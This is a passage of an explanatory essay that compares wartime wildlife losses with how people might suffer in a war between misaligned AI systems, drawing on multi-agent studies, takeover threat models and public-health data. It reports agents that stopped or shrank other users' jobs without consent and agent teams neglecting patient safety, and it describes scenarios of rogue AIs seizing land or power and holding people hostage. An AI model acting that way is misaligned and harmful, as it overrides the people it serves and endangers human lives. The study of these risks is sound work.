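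The agents' behaviour is a plausible explanation, though the analysis doesn't quite prove it. Another AI model labelled the agents' actions from the transcripts, and it knew each run's result. It had instructions to support every label with a quotation, but knowing the result could still have influenced its labels.

A second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles, produced weaker evidence. Many of the articles were popular misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but the gaps were smaller, ranging from 3 points for Mythos Preview to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

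Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help in either task. The most effective remedy was making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied something closer to rivalry, in which agents work for different people who want the same limited resource. It compared teams, in which each person had a separate agent, with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. Agents in a team could message one another. The results below are for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible result.

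| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers' queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| A clinic's appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and find new times for the patients they displaced. Missing information explains only part of the failure. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. For 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed to book in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. When Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers told them and finish booking before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3 percent, well above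 the coordinator's.

Some agents in the computing scenarios also interfered with one another. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. This differs somewhat from the selfishness that Hendrycks predicted, because the group usually benefited even though some users' jobs were stopped or shrunk.

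### Why these experiments reveal little about war

The agents in both studies did simulated office work. None had an enemy trying to destroy it, and none controlled weapons or had to choose between its own survival and someone else's. In the sepsis study, all the agents were on the same side. Both studies also used goals or requests designed to conflict, so their failure rates don't measure how often agents neglect people in ordinary use.

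The failures also don't show the kind of indifference at issue here. A programmer agent that ignores a fault in someone else's part of the program may be following its instructions, and agents that meddled with everything would be dangerous in other ways. A few sentences of instructions or a change in who was responsible often fixed the problem. But in a war between misaligned AI systems, there might be nobody who could give the systems new instructions.

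The sepsis study suggests that people could be harmed even if no individual AI system is indifferent to them. The same model protected fewer patients when it worked in a team than when it worked alone. If one side in a war consisted of thousands of agents, each with a narrow task, it might neglect people more than any of those agents would alone.

### When the belligerents do care

Human armies have this problem too. Many soldiers like animals, and some armed groups have promised to protect them. But Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are generally bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have little to do with their main work. Keeping rats away from a small brown bird on Midway was one such priority for the navy. The men there enjoyed the seabirds but didn't keep rats off the islands, though doing so would probably have cost very little by the standards of the Pacific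 war.

AI systems at war might treat people better than humans at war treat wildlife. A system that can run many copies of itself could give one of them the sole job of looking after people, like the agent responsible for safety in the sepsis experiment. But that copy would need computing power and the authority to overrule others, and a system losing a war might take both away.

The wartime losses of wildlife are therefore evidence that some concern may not be enough to protect people, but not that AI systems would have none. Nobody trained sailors to look after albatrosses, but developers do train AI systems to help people. A system that kept even part of that training could care more about people than most soldiers care about birds.

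## Which causes of wildlife loss could also harm people in an AI war?

If AI systems went to war and gave human welfare little weight, how much people suffered would depend on whether they relied on things the fighting would destroy or take away, and on whether they could stop the war, escape it or bargain for their safety. Each cause of wildlife loss would harm people only under particular conditions.

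| Effect of war on wildlife | What it would take for people |
|---|---|
| Killing for meat and ivory | AI systems want people's land, energy or labour enough to take it |
| Loss of protection | Food, water, power or medical care fails for longer than people's reserves last |
| Deaths from mines, bombs and chemicals | People live near the targets or return to contaminated land |
| Damage to habitat | Air, water, temperature or food supplies change by more than people can cope with |
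| Refuge effect | The belligerents stay out of places where people can live |

### Taking what people have

Hunters and soldiers killed elephants and buffalo for meat and ivory. AI systems have no use for either, but they might have a use for people's land, electricity or labour.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how demand for land could kill people without anyone intending it. In the scenario, robots become the world's main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and people have too little money or political power to change this. Machines treat violent protesters as pests and kill them, and most other people die within a few years from starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.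 The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

Covering most farmland would take an enormous industry. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts, and a solar farm produces roughly 7 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying all that electricity from solar farms would take

3.5 trillion / 7 = 500 billion square metres, or 500,000 km²

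This is about 3 percent of the world's cropland, and machines could use deserts first. If AI industry reached that size and then doubled every year, after about five years it would need as much land as all the world's cropland. A war of a few months would probably end before land became the problem.

Taking what people already use would be much quicker. The soldiers on Wake Island ate the rails after losing their supplies. Similarly, an AI system that had lost its own power stations might take a city's electricity the same day.

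People would be safer if the AI systems still needed them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that people would lose their bargaining power in trade if automated companies could sustain and expand an economy without them.

People could also be useful as hostages. Rebels in Congo threatened gorillas because outsiders valued them, and an AI system could threaten people if its rival cared about them. The rival's concern could therefore endanger people as well as protect them. According to the notes from Redwood Research, having more rogue AI systems makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic.

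### Who would be the rangers?

Park rangers protect animals mainly from people. Police similarly protect people from other people, and engineers who can shut down a dangerous AI system might protect people from that system.

But people also rely on others for things that wild animals get for themselves. An antelope still has grass and a river after the rangers leave, but a city has very little water once its pumps stop, and most of its residents have nowhere to grow food. The failure of food, water, power and medical services is therefore the closest match for the loss of rangers. It is more dangerous in one way, because it can kill people even if nobody attacks them.

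Levy (2025), in *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, attributes most illness and death in human wars to damaged infrastructure and forced displacement. About 95 percent of deaths during the civil war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were not due to weapons. In Darfur, in western Sudan, war caused an estimated 300,000 additional deaths between 2004 and 2008, more than four-fifths of them not due to violence. Of the eight famines that killed at least 50,000 people between 1990 and 2021, seven were related to armed conflict.

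Medical care can collapse quickly. Sudan had about 7,300 primary care centres and 540 public hospitals before its current war began in April 2023. By March 2025, only 16 percent of the centres and 14 percent of the hospitals were still operating, according to *Public health in Sudan*.

*Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) estimated these indirect deaths worldwide, using data from 193 countries between 1990 and 2017. It compared each country's death rate with its own rate in other years, excluded deaths from the fighting itself, and allowed for changes in income, education, drought and several other conditions. A war, meaning a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, was associated with 81.5 more deaths per 100,000 people the following year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval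 from 14.3 to 148.8.

Over the whole period, this adds up to 29.4 million deaths, about 21 million of them from infectious diseases, malnutrition and conditions affecting mothers and newborns. Death rates rose by the largest percentage among children aged five and under.

Indirect deaths probably outnumber battle deaths, but it is unclear whether there are about twice as many or 20 times as many. The main model gives a total of about a million indirect deaths a year, roughly 20 times the 50,000 or so annual battle deaths that Levy gives for conflicts involving states. But another version of the model gave only 1.8 extra civilian deaths for each battle death. The main model's total is probably much higher because it applies the same added death rate to a country's whole population, so a war in one corner of a very large country adds a great many deaths.

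Jawad and colleagues found no detectable effect from smaller conflicts (25 to 999 battle deaths a year). But wildlife in African parks declined even where conflict was infrequent, and the number of people killed made no detectable difference. Hospitals and farms may withstand a minor conflict better than a few rangers can. If so, the wildlife data overstate the danger of a small war to people. However, countries are much larger than parks, so a small conflict could kill many people locally without noticeably changing the national death rate.

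An AI war could interrupt these services without anyone attacking people. One system might bomb a power station to stop its rival's computers, and the power cut would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment. A system that ran a city's water supply might also divert its computing power to the war, much as some rangers in South Sudan reportedly left their posts to rejoin armed groups.

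The failures could be deadlier than in past wars if AI systems fought worldwide, because there might be nowhere safer for refugees to go and nowhere that could spare aid. About 123 million people were displaced in mid-2024, according to Levy, including 44 million refugees who had crossed a border. The 72 million displaced within their own countries were generally far worse off, with too little food, water, shelter, medical care and security.

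### Weapons and damaged habitat

Weapons mostly kill people and animals near the target. If AI systems fought mainly by hacking each other, or attacked data centres far from towns, their weapons might kill few people directly.

Some weapons remain dangerous long after a war. Levy reports that an estimated 110 million landmines in at least 58 countries kill or maim at least 1,000 people a month. Unlike deer, people can understand a warning sign, but they may still enter a minefield if they need to farm or collect firewood there. A mine costs as little as $3 to make and at least $300 to remove, so clearing the weapons left by an AI war could cost far more than making them.

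Automated weapons might also keep fighting after their original purpose is gone. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments program fleets of drones to counterattack whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses a further line and provokes another counterattack, and the cycle can continue even as the people the drones were meant to defend die out.

Habitat damage could harm people much farther from the fighting. Critch and Krueger point out that people need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food, and suitable temperatures, air pressure and radiation levels. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with machines to protect them. Changes that hardly affect an AI system could therefore kill people.

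Critch and Krueger apply this argument to AI that changes the Earth at least as much as people have and that people cannot stop. Any particular change may be unlikely to kill everyone, but there are many ways for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that people need ten conditions and that an AI war has a 5 percent chance of ruining each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one condition is

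1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent

The argument is strong for AI industry that grows for decades without regard for people, but weaker for a short war. Critch and Krueger compare careless use of such powerful AI to picking a planet at random, which would probably be uninhabitable. But a war would start on an Earth that is already habitable, and using up much of the atmosphere's oxygen would take an immense industry. AI systems would also have their own reasons to avoid some kinds of damage, because strong radiation damages computer chips and data centres have to stay cool. They don't need crops, though, so people are probably most vulnerable to losing their food supply.

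Nuclear war could reduce food supplies far from the fighting. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool much of the planet, although researchers still disagree about how severe this would be. New Zealand is far from the likely targets, but its crop yields could still fall by 8 to 61 percent in such a nuclear winter, according to models reported in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. If temperatures fell by 3 °C, wheat in the Canterbury region would ripen about 40 days late, and grain farther south might not ripen fully. An AI war might not involve nuclear weapons, but if it did, living on a remote island would only partly protect people.

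War could also make ordinary industrial damage more deadly. Critch and Krueger note that people may be able to survive a technology's effects at first, then lose that ability when a conflict destroys the resources or coordination they relied on. For example, people can live beside a polluted river if a treatment plant cleans their water, but the river could poison them if a bomb destroys the plant.

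### Could people find a refuge?

Animals in the Korean Demilitarized Zone benefit from danger that keeps people out. This makes the zone a misleading model for a human refuge in an AI war, which would need something that kept AI systems out but still let people live there.

Danger that deters soldiers might not deter machines. Suppose that anyone or anything crossing a minefield has a 10 percent chance of setting off a mine. If an army values a soldier's life at $1 million, the expected loss from each crossing is

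0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If an AI system would lose only a $5,000 robot, its expected loss is

0.1 × $5,000 = $500

The AI system would therefore cross for a much smaller gain. It could also run the same software in another robot the next day, whereas an army would have to train another soldier.

AI systems would be more likely to avoid land that was worthless to them, with little sunlight or metal and nothing nearby that a rival wanted. They might also stay out of a place for fear of restarting a war, as the two Koreas mostly stay out of the demilitarized zone between them. But one of the AI systems might see people who settled in such a buffer zone as a threat, and those people would be in great danger if the truce failed.

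Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, used 152 documents to assess which places could best withstand disasters such as nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks and pandemics. No place did well against all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised supplies often helped, but some of these features conflict. An isolated island may escape a pandemic but have trouble importing fuel. Australia did well against the widest range of disasters, though it would still need trade and international cooperation. Jehn and colleagues treat their country results as illustrative because they depend partly on which countries earlier studies happened to mention.

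They did not consider a war between AI systems, in which some of Australia's advantages as a refuge from nuclear war might not help. Its open land, strong sunlight and large mineral deposits could make it one of the first places where an AI system would try to build solar farms and factories.

Shelters are another option, but Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that they would be of limited use against runaway AI, because such a powerful and hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. An indifferent system might not look for survivors, so shelters could be more useful in the kind of war considered here. But their supplies would have to outlast the danger. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers hold about four and a half months of food, and that American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days.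 Shelters like these could keep people alive through a short war, but not through decades of industrial expansion afterwards.

### What people can do that animals cannot

People can understand what a war is about, which gives them options that wild animals don't have. They can work out which power stations an AI system is likely to attack and leave the area beforehand. They can also store food, repair what breaks, offer to help one side or threaten to sabotage the other.

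Preparation could prevent many of the deaths from starvation that would follow a collapse of farming. According to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, nutritionally adequate diets seem technically achievable even in a severe nuclear winter if people rapidly produce foods suited to the conditions. Jehn and colleagues mention that people could convert breweries and paper mills to make food, but the factories would still need power, and people would have to be free to run them.

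People also have an advantage over wildlife because they can repair their infrastructure. Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly restored electricity after Russian attacks on the grid. But Critch and Krueger warn that people could become physically and mentally weaker if machines did most of their work. If AI systems ran the grid for 20 years, few engineers might still know how to restart it without them.

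People may also have something to bargain with. Greenblatt suggests in the Redwood Research notes that killing fewer people could help AI systems keep human allies for a transitional period. Threatening sabotage is riskier because carrying out the threat could make people belligerents.

These abilities also take time to use, and complex supply networks may not allow much. A city with three days' food can't wait for negotiations, rebuild a bridge or learn to farm differently before the food runs out, as a town with a year's food could. Wild animals lack our options, but most of them don't depend on deliveries.

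### How long recovery would take

People reproduce much more slowly than most of the animals that recovered well after wars. The following calculation is arithmetic, not a forecast of how many people an AI war would kill. If a population falls to 4 percent of its original size, it must multiply by 25 to recover. With steady growth at an annual rate g, the number of years needed is

t = ln(25) / ln(1 + g)

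| Annual growth | Years to recover from 4 percent |
|---|---|
| 15 percent | 23 |
| 2 percent | about 160 |
| 1 percent | about 320 |

The total weight of Gorongosa's large plant-eaters grew by about 15 percent a year after the war. The human population grew by about 2 percent a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, when medicine and farming were improving in much of the world. After a terrible war, it might grow much more slowly, either because conditions were worse or because survivors chose to have few children.

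Four percent of today's population is about 330 million people. The world last had roughly that many in the late Middle Ages and took around 600 years to reach 8 billion, growing by an average of about half a percent a year. People who still had modern tools and knowledge could perhaps recover faster. They might also have good lives long before their numbers recovered, since 330 million is close to the population of the United States.

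A tiny group would take far longer to recover. Beckstead quotes an estimate that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. Even if their numbers grew steadily by 1 percent a year, they would take about 1,800 years to reach today's population. A group that small could also die out from a disease or a bad harvest before it grew.

Gorongosa's managers were able to restock the park with animals from elsewhere. If an AI war spared some countries, their people could likewise help to rebuild others. If it devastated every country, no unharmed society would be left to send doctors or settlers. The only powerful helper left might be an AI system, which would help only if its goals included human recovery.

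### A better comparison than wild herbivores?

Much of the best evidence on war and wildlife comes from wild herbivores, but they are an odd model for people in cities. They find their own food, and many died because armed people hunted them. Isolated human communities and domestic animals differ from city dwellers in other ways, and each, used as a model, would suggest a different danger.

Beckstead cites an estimate by the advocacy organisation Survival International that there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. They know how to live without modern technology, so a failure of the world's power grids might hardly affect them. But they are vulnerable to diseases that most other people can resist. Beckstead thinks it would be very hard for most catastrophes to kill all of these peoples at once.

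Like wild herbivores, these communities find their own food, but they can also reason about outsiders, avoid them and resist them. Using them as the model makes failing services seem less important, and the loss of land and the spread of disease more important. It also makes human extinction look less likely, because an AI war would have to damage even remote forests to kill everyone. But the model is little help in predicting what would happen to the billions of people who can't live off a forest.

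Domestic animals are a better model for those billions because they depend on others for food and care. Martsiv and colleagues expected the war in Ukraine to affect dogs in some of the same ways as people, including through higher mortality and food shortages. They found that dogs weighed an average of 1.48 pounds per inch of height at the front line and 2.39 in the safer west. Dogs in the two areas were about equally tall, averaging 40 and 38 centimetres, so height doesn't explain the difference. Across the country, dogs tended to be thinner where more violent events had occurred within 50 kilometres.

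The refuge effect that helps deer when people flee a war can reverse for dogs, because the people who flee may be the ones who fed them. If AI systems ran a region's farms, power and water, their departure could be disastrous for residents, even if it ended the fighting there. An uncontacted community might welcome their departure because it wouldn't depend on those services.

Dogs are still an imperfect comparison. Unlike people, they can't store food for the winter or repair a pump, and many people are fond of them. People still do much of the work that keeps other people alive, so they depend less on AI systems than dogs do on people. The comparison will become closer if AI systems take over more of that work.
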